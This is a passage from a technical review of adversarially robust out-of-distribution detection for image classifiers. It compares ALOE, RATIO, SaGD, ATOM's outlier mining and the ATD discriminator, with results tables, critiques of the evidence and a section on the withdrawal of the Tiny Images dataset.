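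At the smallest budget, the training attack took only two steps, because the number of steps was set by ⌊255ε + 1⌋, which adds one step for each extra brightness level in the budget. Two steps of one level each can move a pixel value from one edge of its allowed range to the other, so the search could reach any corner of the budget, but it could correct its direction only once. The test attack took ten steps of the same size, so it could correct its direction more often.

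### What each part of ALOE contributes

Chen and colleagues also trained two reduced versions. ADV keeps only the first term of the objective, so it attacks the labelled images and uses no outliers. AOE attacks the labelled images and adds ordinary outlier exposure with clean outliers. The table compares them with methods that attack nothing during training. As in the earlier test of outlier exposure, the attack altered both in-distribution and OOD inputs with a budget of 1/255. The scores are averages over six OOD datasets.

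| Method | Labelled images in training | Outliers in training | CIFAR-10 FPR at 95% TPR | CIFAR-10 AUROC | CIFAR-100 AUROC | GTSRB AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | Clean | None | 99.98% | 10.34% | 2.39% | 73.27% |
| Outlier exposure | Clean | Clean | 99.99% | 25.13% | 2.94% | 96.09% |
| ADV | Attacked | None | 98.44% | 66.73% | 41.34% | 94.83% |
| AOE | Attacked | Clean | 88.91% | 78.39% | 53.80% | 98.35% |
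| ALOE | Attacked | Attacked | 53.99% | 91.26% | 61.20% | 98.95% |

On CIFAR-10, attacking the labelled images raised AUROC the most, by 56 points without outliers and 53 with clean outliers. Attacking the outliers as well added another 13. At a fixed threshold, attacking the outliers mattered more. Attacking the labelled images barely reduced the share of attacked OOD images that the detector accepted, while attacking the outliers cut it from 89% to 54%.

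A detector that accepts more than half of all attacked OOD images is still a poor safeguard, and these attacks had a budget of only one brightness level. ALOE did much worse on CIFAR-100, where its AUROC was only 61.20% and it accepted 92.01% of attacked OOD images. On GTSRB, where outlier exposure was already fairly robust, AOE did nearly as well as ALOE.

Each method was run only once, so the 0.6-point gap between AOE and ALOE on traffic signs could easily be due to chance. The gaps of 13 points on CIFAR-10 and 7 on CIFAR-100 are harder to attribute to chance, particularly as both favor the same method, but single runs don't show how much such scores vary.

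The comparison also leaves out the combination ACET uses, attacked outliers with clean labelled images. It shows that attacking the labelled images helps a great deal when the outliers are clean, but not how much of ALOE's score would remain if training attacked only the outliers.

The paper's headline improvement of 58.4 points on CIFAR-10 is the difference in attacked AUROC between ALOE plus ODIN (92.69%) and outlier exposure plus ODIN (34.29%). ODIN is a detection method that divides the logits by a large constant and slightly changes each input before scoring it. Without ODIN, ALOE scored 91.26%. The test attack targeted the plain softmax output and didn't account for ODIN's change to the input, so an attack designed for ODIN might remove the extra 1.43 points.

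### Do altered images stay in-distribution?

An altered stop sign still counts as in-distribution because Chen and colleagues define attacks to include only changes that preserve what the image shows. Such changes can't move an image into or out of the distribution.

Chen and colleagues also tested detectors on images altered to fool the classifier instead of the detector. They attacked CIFAR test images with ten steps of PGD and a budget of 1/255, then measured the share each detector rejected at 95% TPR, the threshold at which it rejects 5% of clean images. Across nine detectors, this share ranged from 4.02% to 12.95% on CIFAR-10 and from 0.06% to 8.08% on CIFAR-100. They conclude that these altered images are closer to in-distribution than to OOD.

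The check is weaker than it looks, and weaker than the argument based on what the images show. Attacks on a classifier often make it confident in a wrong class, and a confidence-based detector accepts confident predictions whether or not they are right. This probably explains why the plain maximum-softmax detector had the lowest rejection rate, rejecting only 0.06% of the altered CIFAR-100 images compared with 5% of clean images. The low rejection rates may therefore reflect the detectors more than the images.

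### RATIO

RATIO (robustness via adversarial training on in- and out-distribution) attacks the same two kinds of image as ALOE. Augustin, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability*, measure the changes in the L2 norm and use a separate budget for each kind of image:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{\text{in}}}\Big[\max_{\|z-x\|_2\le\varepsilon_i}-\log p_y(z)\Big]\;+\;\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_{\text{out}}}\Big[\max_{\|z-x\|_2\le\varepsilon_o}-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log p_k(z)\Big]$$

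They interpret λ as the ratio of OOD to in-distribution inputs the network will receive in use, and they trained on equal numbers of each.

For CIFAR and SVHN, the budget was 0.25 or 0.5 for labelled images (ε_i) and 1 for outliers (ε_o). An L2 change of 0.25, spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR image, shifts each value by a little over one brightness level, and a change of 1 shifts each by about 4.6 levels. The labelled images need the smaller budget because the network has to keep giving them the same label, and a large change can make an image look like another class, which would make that label wrong. Larger budgets also tend to lower accuracy on clean images.

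RATIO also searches for longer on outliers, using 20 to 40 steps of PGD on each, compared with 7 on each labelled image. On labelled images, the search raises the highest wrong logit relative to the correct one, because Augustin and colleagues found that over so few steps this increased the cross-entropy more than targeting the cross-entropy directly.

To test detection, they attacked only the OOD inputs, using 100 steps of an improved PGD with five restarts and an L2 budget of 1. The table shows average AUROC over six kinds of OOD input, two of which are noise.

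| Method | Budget for labelled images | Outliers in training | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | Clean | None | 1.6% | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Outlier exposure | Clean | Clean | 8.7% | 18.2% | 14.6% |
| Adversarial training | 0.25 | None | 42.0% | 48.3% | 24.8% |
| Adversarial training | 0.5 | None | 57.4% | 51.1% | 29.9% |
| ACET | Clean | Attacked | 81.9% | 96.0% | Training failed |
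| RATIO | 0.25 | Attacked | 84.3% | 97.5% | 54.5% |
| RATIO | 0.5 | Attacked | 83.6% | 97.5% | 55.5% |

The two kinds of noise raise RATIO's CIFAR-100 average because they are easier to reject than photographs. With the smaller budget, RATIO's AUROC under attack was 97.5% on uniform noise but 28.9% on CIFAR-10 images. Its average over the four sets of photographs was about 40%, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

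This table includes a method that attacks only the outliers, which the ALOE experiments lacked. That method, ACET, scored nearly as well as RATIO on CIFAR-10 and SVHN. The CIFAR-10 comparison isn't quite fair because ACET used a smaller network and a shorter training schedule, but on SVHN the networks were of the same type. When an attacker can alter only OOD inputs, attacking the labelled images in training seems to add very little.

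The benefit shows in how accurately the classifier labels attacked images. Augustin and colleagues measured how often each classifier still gave the correct label after an L2 attack with a budget of 0.5. On SVHN, accuracy was 28.8% for ACET and 64.8% for RATIO with the smaller budget. On CIFAR-10, it was 52.3% for ACET and 70.5% for the same version of RATIO. These scores don't fully answer the stop-sign question, because a network can choose the correct label with too little confidence for the detector to accept the image. The RATIO detection tests didn't include attacks that lower confidence.

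Training on attacked outliers may also make the network more robust on labelled images. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under attack rose from 65.0% with adversarial training alone to 70.5% with RATIO, at the same attack budget for labelled images. Augustin and colleagues suggest that both loss terms train the network to keep its output constant under small changes, so the outliers act as extra training data. ALOE's results support this only in part. With a budget of 1/255, accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 was 84.81% without outliers (ADV), 78.60% with clean outliers (AOE) and 84.02% with attacked outliers (ALOE). Attacking the outliers recovered most of the accuracy lost by adding clean ones, but did not raise it above the level reached without outliers.

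Joint training was also more stable. With a large network on CIFAR-10, ACET repeatedly ended up with an average confidence of about 10%, the minimum, even on the CIFAR-10 test images. A smaller network avoided the problem, but no version of ACET worked on CIFAR-100. RATIO uses the same outlier term but trained without difficulty on both datasets. Attacking the labelled images probably helps because the first term then penalises low confidence throughout the neighbourhood of each labelled image, which counteracts the outlier term's push towards uniform outputs.

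### A defence without outliers

If attacking the labelled images helps so much, a detector might not need outliers at all. ADV was a weak version of this idea. *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2025) proposes a more elaborate version, SaGD, which trains on attacked in-distribution images and no outliers. SaGD uses a different attack, detection score and weight update from ADV.

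The training attack, Jitter, first rescales the logits to a fixed range so that very large or very small logits don't weaken the gradient. It then adds random noise to the resulting probabilities and moves them away from the correct label. Once it has fooled the network, it also favours smaller changes to keep the altered image close to the original.

SaGD compares images by their embeddings, the lists of numbers the network computes just before its output layer, instead of using confidence. Training groups the embeddings of each class together and separates the classes, using two curved geometries, a hypersphere and a hyperbolic space. At test time, the detector rejects an input if its embedding is too far from the k-th nearest embedding of a training image.

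The third change, sharpness-aware minimisation, searches over the weights as well as the pixels. Adversarial training tends to produce a loss that rises steeply when the weights change slightly, which makes training harder to complete. Before each update, SaGD moves the weights a short distance in the direction that increases the loss and computes the gradient there. It then uses that gradient to update the original weights. This favours weights whose loss stays low when they change slightly. SaGD uses a version of the technique adapted to curved spaces.

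The tests used five attacks with an L∞ budget of 8/255 on both in-distribution and OOD images. They compared SaGD with ATOM and ATD (an adversarially trained discriminator), both of which train on outliers. The averages in the table cover six OOD datasets and include results for the five attacks and for unattacked images.

| Method | CIFAR-10 FPR at 95% TPR | CIFAR-10 AUROC | CIFAR-100 FPR at 95% TPR | CIFAR-100 AUROC |
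|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATOM | 56.13% | 79.08% | 76.82% | 80.12% |
| ATD | 42.59% | 87.36% | 67.58% | 77.41% |
| SaGD | 27.68% | 94.83% | 49.87% | 87.59% |

Most of SaGD's advantage came from training on attacked images. Removing the Jitter attack lowered its average AUROC on CIFAR-10 from 94.83% to 80.37%. The AUROC fell only to 94.48% without the sharpness-aware step, although the FPR rose from 27.68% to 32.35%. Training with PGD instead of Jitter lowered the average AUROC to 71.66%.

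SaGD's scores at 8/255 are higher than ALOE's at 1/255, but the attacks on SaGD were probably much weaker tests of a detector. All five are standard attacks for changing a classifier's label. To fool this detector, an attack would have to move an OOD input's embedding towards the training images, and the paper describes no attack that does this. On CIFAR-100, SaGD accepted 48.31% of OOD images under PGD and 50.89% without an attack, so the attack made the detector's task slightly easier. Undefended networks also performed unusually well under attack. A detector based on the entropy of an ordinary CIFAR-10 network's output kept an AUROC of 48.00% under PGD, whereas the attack used by Chen and colleagues reduced an ordinary network's AUROC to 10.34% with one eighth of the perturbation budget.

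## Which outliers should be picked from a large pool?

Outlier exposure and the later version of ACET both draw their outliers at random from a pool of millions of photographs. The network soon learns little from most of these images. Chen and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on random outliers and, after 30 of 100 epochs (passes through the labelled data), scored 400,000 fresh candidates from the pool. The network already gave most of them a probability close to 1 of belonging to none of its classes. Their method, ATOM (adversarial training with informative outlier mining), therefore ranks the candidates before each epoch and trains only on those in one part of the ranking.

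### How ATOM selects and trains

ATOM's network has an extra output for everything outside its K classes, like the background class that Sehwag and colleagues used. The probability of this extra class is the OOD score, and the detector rejects any input whose score reaches a threshold. If the detector accepts the input, the classifier labels it with the most probable of the K ordinary classes. The objective is

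$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{\text{in}}}\big[-\log p_y(x)\big]\;+\;\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim S}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}-\log p_{K+1}(x+\delta)\Big]$$

where S is the current selection of outliers and λ is 1. The second term is small only if the extra class keeps a high probability under every allowed change to an outlier. Unlike ALOE and RATIO, ATOM doesn't attack the labelled images, so its training offers no direct protection against the stop-sign attack, which the tests don't cover either.

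One epoch on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 works as follows:

1. Draw 400,000 candidates at random from the pool.
2. Compute each candidate's OOD score with the current network, without attacking the image.
3. Sort the candidates from the lowest score to the highest. The network finds the low-scoring ones hardest to reject.
4. Skip a fraction q of the candidates, starting from the hardest, and keep the next 100,000.
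5. Train for one epoch on batches of 64 labelled images and 128 of the kept outliers. Attack half of the outliers in each batch with five steps of PGD and an L∞ budget of 8/255, and leave the other half clean.

On CIFAR-10, Chen and colleagues set q to 0.125, so ATOM skips the 50,000 hardest candidates and keeps those ranked from 50,001 to 150,000. On CIFAR-100, q is 0.5 and ATOM skips 200,000. The largest possible q is 0.75, which leaves only the easiest quarter. Scoring adds little computation because each candidate needs just one pass through the network. Training ATOM took about 21 hours on one GPU, compared with 17 for ACET.

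### A selection from eight candidates

Suppose we have a pool of eight candidate outliers for training a CIFAR-10 network and keep a quarter of them, as ATOM does. The pictures and scores are invented. The loss is −log of the OOD score.

| Rank | Picture | OOD score | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dog | 0.03 | 3.51 |
| 2 | Wolf | 0.20 | 1.61 |
| 3 | Goat | 0.35 | 1.05 |
| 4 | Tractor | 0.60 | 0.51 |
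| 5 | Bridge | 0.91 | 0.09 |
| 6 | Sofa | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| 7 | Flower | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| 8 | Page of text | 0.99 | 0.01 |

With q = 0.125, ATOM skips one candidate and keeps the wolf and the goat. Both are near outliers, which resemble CIFAR-10 animals but belong to none of the ten classes. With q = 0.75, it keeps the flower and the page of text, whose combined loss is only 0.03, so training on their clean versions barely changes the network.

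With q = 0 it keeps the dog and the wolf. The dog is one of the unlabelled pictures of CIFAR-10 classes left in the pool, and it accounts for about half of the eight candidates' total loss. The ranking doesn't separate the dog from a useful near outlier, because both have low scores. Skipping the first few candidates is a crude way to discard such pictures, and it discards some near outliers too.

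The ranking also uses clean scores, but an outlier that is easy when clean may be hard when attacked. If PGD lowers the score of the page of text from 0.99 to 0.05, for example, its loss rises from 0.01 to 3.00, and it becomes one of the most useful images in the set. Ranking candidates by their attacked scores would avoid this problem but require running PGD on all 400,000 of them in every epoch.

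### What mining and attacks each contribute

Chen and colleagues compared ATOM with two reduced versions. One trains on attacked outliers drawn at random, and the other mines outliers but does not attack them. The table gives averages for CIFAR-10 over six OOD datasets. The test attack used 40 steps of PGD with a budget of 8/255.

| Training | Clean FPR at 95% TPR | Attacked FPR at 95% TPR | Attacked AUROC |
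|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks, random outliers | 2.65% | 44.31% | 68.64% |
| Mining, no attacks | 1.87% | 99.90% | 1.22% |
| ATOM (mining and attacks) | 1.69% | 20.55% | 88.94% |

Mining alone gives no protection against attacks, because a network can learn to reject images of wolves and goats while its output still changes sharply with small changes to those images. When combined with attacks during training, mining more than halved the share of attacked OOD images that the detector accepted. The reduction on CIFAR-100 was similar, from 70.33% to 38.72%.

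The paper's comparison with ACET makes mining look more important than it is. ATOM's attacked FPR on CIFAR-10 is 53.9 points lower than ACET's, but mining accounts for only 24 of those points. The other 30 are the difference between ACET and the version of ATOM with random outliers. Those two methods were trained with the same pool and attack settings, and differ mainly in the extra class. By AUROC, however, that version of ATOM did about 9 points worse than ACET.

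The two measures can disagree because FPR counts how many attacked images pass the threshold, while AUROC depends on how many in-distribution images each attacked image outranks. Suppose a detector accepts 20 of 100 attacked images, and the other 80 rank below every in-distribution image. If the 20 rank above every in-distribution image, the AUROC is 80%. If they barely pass the threshold, they outrank only the 5% of in-distribution images that the detector rejects, and the AUROC is 99%. The two cases are equally bad for a deployed detector with a fixed threshold, because it accepts 20 attacked images in both.

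ATOM's results also varied widely between datasets. Under attack, it accepted 0.38% of cropped LSUN scenes but 52.76% of shrunken ones. It also accepted 52.48% of attacked iSUN images, but only about 10% or less for each of the other datasets. On clean images, ATOM accepted less than 1% of iSUN and of both LSUN versions, so the clean results did not reveal this weakness. With 100 steps of PGD and five restarts, ATOM's average FPR rose from 20.55% to 26.88%, and its AUROC fell to 83.78%.

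### How many of the hardest outliers to skip

Chen and colleagues trained ATOM with five values of q on three datasets, using Tiny Images as the outlier pool. Each cell gives the FPR at 95% TPR and the AUROC under PGD attacks on the OOD inputs.

| Outliers | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| q = 0 | 7.02% / 98.00% | 36.80% / 73.11% | 68.32% / 65.75% |
| q = 0.125 | 39.61% / 82.92% | 20.55% / 88.94% | 34.66% / 87.54% |
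| q = 0.25 | 52.39% / 71.34% | 24.93% / 94.83% | 40.37% / 82.68% |
| q = 0.5 | 59.72% / 65.59% | 22.39% / 95.16% | 38.72% / 88.03% |
| q = 0.75 | 66.20% / 57.16% | 21.87% / 93.37% | 62.66% / 78.70% |
| Random | Not reported | 44.31% / 68.64% | 70.33% / 58.84% |

For SVHN, the hardest outliers are clearly the best, and results get steadily worse as q rises. Chen and colleagues treat house numbers and Tiny Images as disjoint, so a low score nearly always indicates a useful near outlier. For CIFAR, the pool still contains unlabelled pictures of the same classes, including near-duplicates of the labelled ones. Skipping the hardest eighth of the candidates greatly improved robustness on both CIFAR datasets.

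Mislabelled outliers seem to do more harm under attack. On CIFAR-10, raising q from 0 to 0.125 lowered the clean FPR by about half a point and the attacked FPR by 16 points. An attack on an unlabelled dog may make it look more like a dog, so the network has to reject an even clearer example of a class it should accept. GOOD takes a similar precaution by applying its strictest requirement only to easier outliers. Labelling errors also have a larger effect under attack in *FrameShield* (2025), a method for detecting anomalies in video. It gets its training labels by applying a threshold to a first model's scores, so the choice of threshold matters more under attack.

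The best q for CIFAR-10 depends on the measure. Attacked FPR is lowest at q = 0.125 (20.55%), but q = 0.5 has a much better AUROC (95.16% instead of 88.94%) and only a slightly higher FPR (22.39%). The FPRs for the four settings from 0.125 to 0.75 are within 4.4 points of each other, which is less than the 6.3 points that the stronger attack added to ATOM's FPR, and each figure comes from a single run. The table is good evidence against q = 0 on CIFAR-10, but it isn't enough to rank the other settings.

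Random outliers gave a worse attacked FPR and AUROC than any of the four q settings, on both CIFAR datasets. This is harder to explain, because the settings 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 divide the sorted candidates into four separate quarters, and a random sample contains roughly equal numbers from each, so its result should fall somewhere in the middle. Removing mislabelled images can't be the whole reason, since q = 0 keeps them. The value of hard outliers can't be either, since q = 0.75 excludes them and still halved the FPR on CIFAR-10. The paper doesn't discuss this, and repeated runs would show whether the random baseline's poor result was due to chance.

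Chen and colleagues chose q using 10,000 held-out images from Tiny Images, not these test results. They picked the value with the lowest average FPR over clean, attacked and corrupted versions. On CIFAR-100, q = 0.25 had a lower FPR than the chosen value on both clean and attacked images, but a higher average because of the corrupted ones. The held-out images are probably too similar to the training outliers to predict test performance well. With q = 0.125, the CIFAR-10 detector accepted 5.42% of them under attack, compared with 20.55% of the images in the test datasets. The pool they come from also contains unlabelled dogs and trucks, so the validation may have favoured detectors that reject some images they should accept.

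### What the Gaussian analysis proves

Chen and colleagues also prove that mining can help in a simplified setting. The in-distribution data are points from a Gaussian with mean μ and variance σ² in each of d dimensions. The detector accepts every point within a distance r of a centre u, and it has to estimate both from data. OOD inputs can follow any distribution that puts at most a small probability ε_τ on points closer to μ than

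$$\tau = \sigma\sqrt d + \sigma\gamma + \varepsilon\sqrt d$$

In high dimensions, nearly all Gaussian points lie at a distance of about σ√d from the mean. The second term is a safety margin set by γ. The third is the L2 length of the largest change that an L∞ budget of ε allows. A detector centred exactly on μ with a radius of σ√d + σγ accepts at most a share ε_τ of OOD inputs under any attack within the budget, and it rejects at most a share exp(−cγ²) of in-distribution inputs, where c is a constant.

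The detector has to estimate μ, so its centre will be slightly off. The margin allows an error of roughly σγ. The average of n in-distribution points misses μ by about σ√(d/n), so without outliers the detector needs about d/γ² in-distribution points.

Outliers can correct the centre, but only if they lie close to the boundary. Suppose that, in one dimension, the correct interval runs from −1 to 1 and the first estimate runs from −0.4 to 1.6. An outlier at 100 is outside both intervals, so it gives no reason to prefer either. An outlier at 1.5 is inside the estimated interval but outside the correct one, so it shows that the estimate is wrong. An in-distribution point at −0.9 that is mislabelled as an outlier favours the wrong estimate, because it lies inside only the correct interval.

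The theorem assumes that a small share ν of the pool consists of useful outliers on a sphere around the in-distribution data, an equal share is in-distribution data, and the rest lies far away. Mining keeps the candidates whose distance from the first estimated centre falls between two limits, which removes nearly everything except the useful outliers. Training then moves the detector's centre to where a ball of a chosen size contains the fewest attacked outliers. With enough outliers, this needs only about d/γ⁴ in-distribution points, fewer by a factor of γ².

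In the paper's own example, γ grows as d^(1/8), and the number of in-distribution points falls from about d^(3/4) to about √d. For d = 3,072, the number of values in a CIFAR image, that is a drop from 413 to 55, ignoring constants and logarithms. The number of outliers that guarantees this result contains the factor exp(Cγ⁴), where C is a large constant. Even with C = 1, the factor is about 10²⁴ in this example, far more than the 79 million pictures in Tiny Images. If the useful outliers cover the sphere evenly, a second version of the theorem needs only about d/(γ²ν²) outliers, or 41,000 when ν is 10%. These numbers are sufficient but may not be necessary.

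The theorem also limits how much the attack can change each pixel. If pixel values had a standard deviation of 0.25, the limit in the same example would be less than a sixth of one brightness level, while ATOM trains with a limit of eight levels.

The proof's treatment of mislabelled data also doesn't match real images. In the theorem, useful outliers lie at a fixed distance beyond the in-distribution data, so two distance limits can separate them. Photographs have no such order, and a network may rank an unlabelled dog in an odd pose as less familiar than a wolf. The theorem shows that suitable limits exist but not how to find them, so it can't predict the best q for CIFAR-10. It does explain why both ends of the ranking can be useless and why the hard end can even be harmful.

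### The withdrawal of Tiny Images

The pool behind most of these results is no longer officially available. According to Silicon Republic's *80m images used to train AI pulled*, its creators built it in 2006 from more than 53,000 nouns copied from WordNet, a database of English words. A program searched the web for each noun and downloaded the images it found. Prabhu and Birhane's *Large image datasets* (2020) drew attention to the offensive categories this produced. VentureBeat's *MIT takes down 80 million tiny images data set* reports nearly 2,000 images labelled with a racial slur, as well as sexual photographs taken without consent.

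The creators took the dataset offline around the start of July 2020, the same year that the papers on ALOE and ATOM appeared, and asked researchers to stop using it and delete their copies. In a statement reproduced by The Next Web (2020), they explained that manual inspection would not reliably find every offensive image, because people often can't recognise what such small images show. *Pitfalls in Machine Learning Research* (2020) adds that even a small number of problematic images can cancel the advantage of such a large collection. Removing the unlabelled dogs and trucks by hand would be difficult for the same reasons.

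Researchers who respect the request can't repeat the Tiny Images experiments exactly. As an alternative, Chen and colleagues tried ImageNet-RC, the collection of random ImageNet crops that improved ACET's results. They don't report how many of the crops still show a CIFAR class, but q = 0 was the best setting for all three datasets with this pool, which suggests that few do.

The table compares the two pools by the FPR at 95% TPR under attack.

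| Method and pool | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| ACET, Tiny Images | 74.45% | 76.27% |
| ATOM, Tiny Images | 20.55% | 38.72% |
| ACET, ImageNet-RC | 17.10% | 26.23% |
| ATOM, ImageNet-RC | 7.46% | 18.32% |

ACET with random outliers from ImageNet-RC did better than ATOM with mined outliers from Tiny Images. Switching the pool from Tiny Images to ImageNet-RC also reduced ATOM's lead over ACET on CIFAR-10 from 54 points to 10. Much of mining's benefit may therefore have come from compensating for a badly matched pool. The experiments did not include ATOM without mining on ImageNet-RC, so the exact share is unknown.

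On clean inputs, ImageNet-RC raised ATOM's FPR on CIFAR-10 from 1.69% to 4.08% but lowered it on CIFAR-100 from 32.30% to 15.49%. ImageNet also has some of the problems that led to the withdrawal of Tiny Images. *Large image datasets* identifies pornographic pictures and photographs taken without consent in ImageNet's 1,000-class version, and calls for their removal.

### Selection methods since ATOM

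Later methods refine how outliers are selected, mostly to improve detection of unattacked OOD inputs. Always choosing the outliers nearest the current boundary is risky early in training, when the boundary is still a poor estimate. *POEM* (Ming, Fan and Li, 2022) instead samples a boundary at random from those that fit the data so far, and selects outliers close to it. Compared with the best greedy method, this reduced the FPR by a relative 42.0% on CIFAR-10 and 24.2% on CIFAR-100.

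The hardest outliers may all be hard for the same reason, as when thousands of them show wolves, so *DOS* (2023) groups the candidates by their features and takes the most informative one from each group. *Long-Tailed Out-of-Distribution Detection with Refined Separate Class Learning* (2025) selects outliers for datasets in which some classes have far more images than others. It takes some that resemble common classes, some that resemble rare ones and some that resemble neither.

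Other researchers filter out the mislabelled images instead of skipping a fixed fraction. *Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) uses a benchmark whose pool deliberately includes in-distribution images. Earlier methods for this benchmark cluster the pool to pick out those images. Such filtering could in principle remove the dog and keep the wolf, which no value of q can do if the wolf has the lower score. It would be a natural addition to training on attacked outliers.

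In *ROAST*, Elnawawy, Mitra and colleagues (2026) combine selection with attacked training examples, but on medical records. They simulate an attack on a model that predicts a patient's condition and find the patients whose data it affects least. They then train the anomaly detector on normal and attacked data from those patients only. This raised the share of attacks detected by an average of 16.2% for attacks that didn't use the model's gradients and by 3.93% for those that did.

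The results are weak evidence about ATOM's problem, because the attacker in *ROAST* doesn't know about the detector and tries to fool only the prediction model. The detector in *ROAST* also has a different goal, which is to flag any altered record, contrary to the stop-sign convention.

Even a well-chosen subset can't supply a kind of image that the pool lacks. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* reports that outlier exposure brought no improvement on MNIST, probably because handwritten digits look very different from natural photographs. It also argues that the features that separate the training data from one set of OOD images often fail to separate it from another.

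Several recent methods for robust detection generate outliers instead of searching for them. *Adversarially Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Lyapunov-Stabilized Embeddings* (2024) creates artificial outliers in the network's embedding space, so it needs no pool of images. *PatchGuard* (2025) distorts parts of the main object in normal images to make anomalies that stay close to the normal data. According to *RODEO*, outliers for adversarial training should be varied and close to the training data, yet clearly different in content.

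## How does an adversarially trained discriminator detect unfamiliar images?

ALOE, RATIO and ACET all use a classifier's confidence to decide whether an image is familiar, so the same class probabilities must identify the class and indicate whether the image belongs to any known class. A discriminator is used only for the second task. It takes an input x and returns one number, D(x), which estimates the probability that x is in-distribution. If D(x) falls below a threshold, the detector rejects the input; otherwise, a separate classifier labels it.

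This change doesn't make a detector robust by itself, because D(x) can rise just as steeply near an outlier as confidence can. Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2022), in *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!*, therefore trained a discriminator on attacked images. Their method, ATD (adversarially trained discriminator), builds on an earlier detector called OpenGAN.

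### OpenGAN

A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two networks that compete during training. The generator G turns random numbers z into fake images, and the discriminator D learns to tell them from real ones. "Adversarial" here refers to this contest, not to attacks on inputs. *Adversarially Learned One-Class Classifier for Novelty Detection* (2018) describes a detector trained through such a contest. Its AUROC on handwritten digits fell from 96.1% to 14.1% when Lo, Oza and Patel attacked it with PGD in *Adversarially Robust One-class Novelty Detection* (2021).

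A GAN's discriminator looks like a ready-made OOD detector, since it learns what the training images look like. The trouble is that a perfect generator would produce images identical in kind to the real ones, which leaves the discriminator nothing to learn from. Kong and Ramanan (2021), in *OpenGAN*, avoid this by saving copies of the discriminator during training and keeping the copy that best separates in-distribution images from a validation set of real outliers. Their objective also includes real outliers:

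$$\max_D \min_G\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_{\text{in}}}[\log D(x)] + \lambda_o\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_{\text{out}}}[\log(1-D(x))] + \lambda_G\,\mathbb{E}_{z}[\log(1-D(G(z)))]$$

The discriminator is trained to give high scores to in-distribution inputs and low scores to both real and generated outliers. The generator is trained to raise the scores that the discriminator gives its outputs.

In the best version, x is an image's features, the numbers that an already trained classifier computes just before its output layer. The generator then produces fake features, which is easier than producing fake images. Kong and Ramanan tested this with TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, as the in-distribution data. A discriminator that worked on pixels and trained on CIFAR-10 outliers had an AUROC of 99.9% on other CIFAR-10 images but only 10.1% on handwritten digits. Averaged over 16 pairings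 of outlier and test datasets, AUROC was 63.4% for pixels, 91.8% for features and 98.4% for features with a generator. It was also 98.4% when the real outliers were used only to choose which saved copy of the discriminator to keep, so that may be their main value.

These results are all for unattacked images. Azizmalayeri and colleagues add that OpenGAN's published tests used the network in training mode, where an image's score depends partly on the other images in the batch.

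### The parts of ATD

ATD has three networks:

- The feature extractor f is a classifier with its last layer removed. Azizmalayeri and colleagues pretrained it with HAT (helper-based adversarial training), a form of adversarial training that sacrifices less accuracy on clean images.
- The generator G turns random numbers into fake features.
- The discriminator D receives features, either from f or from G, and returns the in-distribution score.

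The full objective is

$$\min_G\max_D\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_{\text{in}}}\Big[\log\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}D(f(x+\delta))\Big]+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_{\text{out}}}\Big[\log\Big(1-\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}D(f(x+\delta))\Big)\Big]+(1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}_z\big[\log(1-D(G(z)))\big]$$

where α, set to 0.5, divides the weight between real and generated outliers. In the first term, PGD changes the pixels of an in-distribution image to lower its score. In the second, it changes the pixels of a real outlier to raise its score. Both attacks follow the gradient through the discriminator and the extractor back to the image. The third term contains no attack. Only G and D appear under the min and max, so the extractor keeps its pretrained weights.

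Suppose an in-distribution photograph has a clean score of 0.9, an outlier has 0.1 and a generated feature vector has 0.2. Without attacks, the objective is log 0.9 + 0.5 log 0.9 + 0.5 log 0.8, or about −0.27. If PGD lowers the photograph's score to 0.6 and raises the outlier's to 0.3, the objective drops to −0.80, and training updates the discriminator to raise it back towards zero. If the generator then learns to produce features that score 0.7, the objective drops further, to −1.29, and the discriminator must also learn to give those features lower scores.

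The experiments used photographs of food as the real outliers and a set of house-number images to select the best discriminator. Training lasted 20 epochs.

### Why not attack the generated features?

Azizmalayeri and colleagues argue that generated outliers need no attack because the generator is already trained to fool the discriminator, and that attacking them would make training unstable. A real outlier stays the same from one epoch to the next, so the discriminator can gradually learn to reject every image within the attack budget around it. Generated outliers change during training, so the surrounding images that the discriminator would have to reject change too.

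The first argument is incomplete because PGD searches for the worst point near one image, whereas the generator only learns to produce features that score well on average. The generator may never find the region near a given image where the score changes steeply, and some of its features may not correspond to any real image. That could be why ATD still needs to attack real outliers.

An illustration with points on a plane gives the design some support. Attacking the in-distribution points during training widened the accepted region around them, which protects them from small shifts. Attacking only the outliers pulled the boundary towards the in-distribution points, which made those points easier to push out of the accepted region. Attacking only the generated points did not make the detector robust on OOD inputs, and adding them to attacks on all the other points did not change the boundary.

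The experiment on images is less conclusive. With CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution data, and both in-distribution and OOD test images attacked, AUROC was 56.0% when the generated images were not attacked during training and 54.6% when they were. The scores on clean test images, and with only the in-distribution or only the OOD images attacked, were also 0.7 to 1.3 points lower when training attacked the generated images. Differences this small might reverse in a second training run, and neither version collapsed. The result therefore supports the claim that attacking generated outliers is unnecessary more than the claim that it is unstable.

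Azizmalayeri and colleagues ran this comparison only on the version without the feature extractor, in which the generator makes images. In the full ATD, the generator makes features, and a budget of eight brightness levels doesn't apply to a feature vector. Attacking the features would require a different budget, which they didn't try.

### Earlier detectors under a two-sided attack

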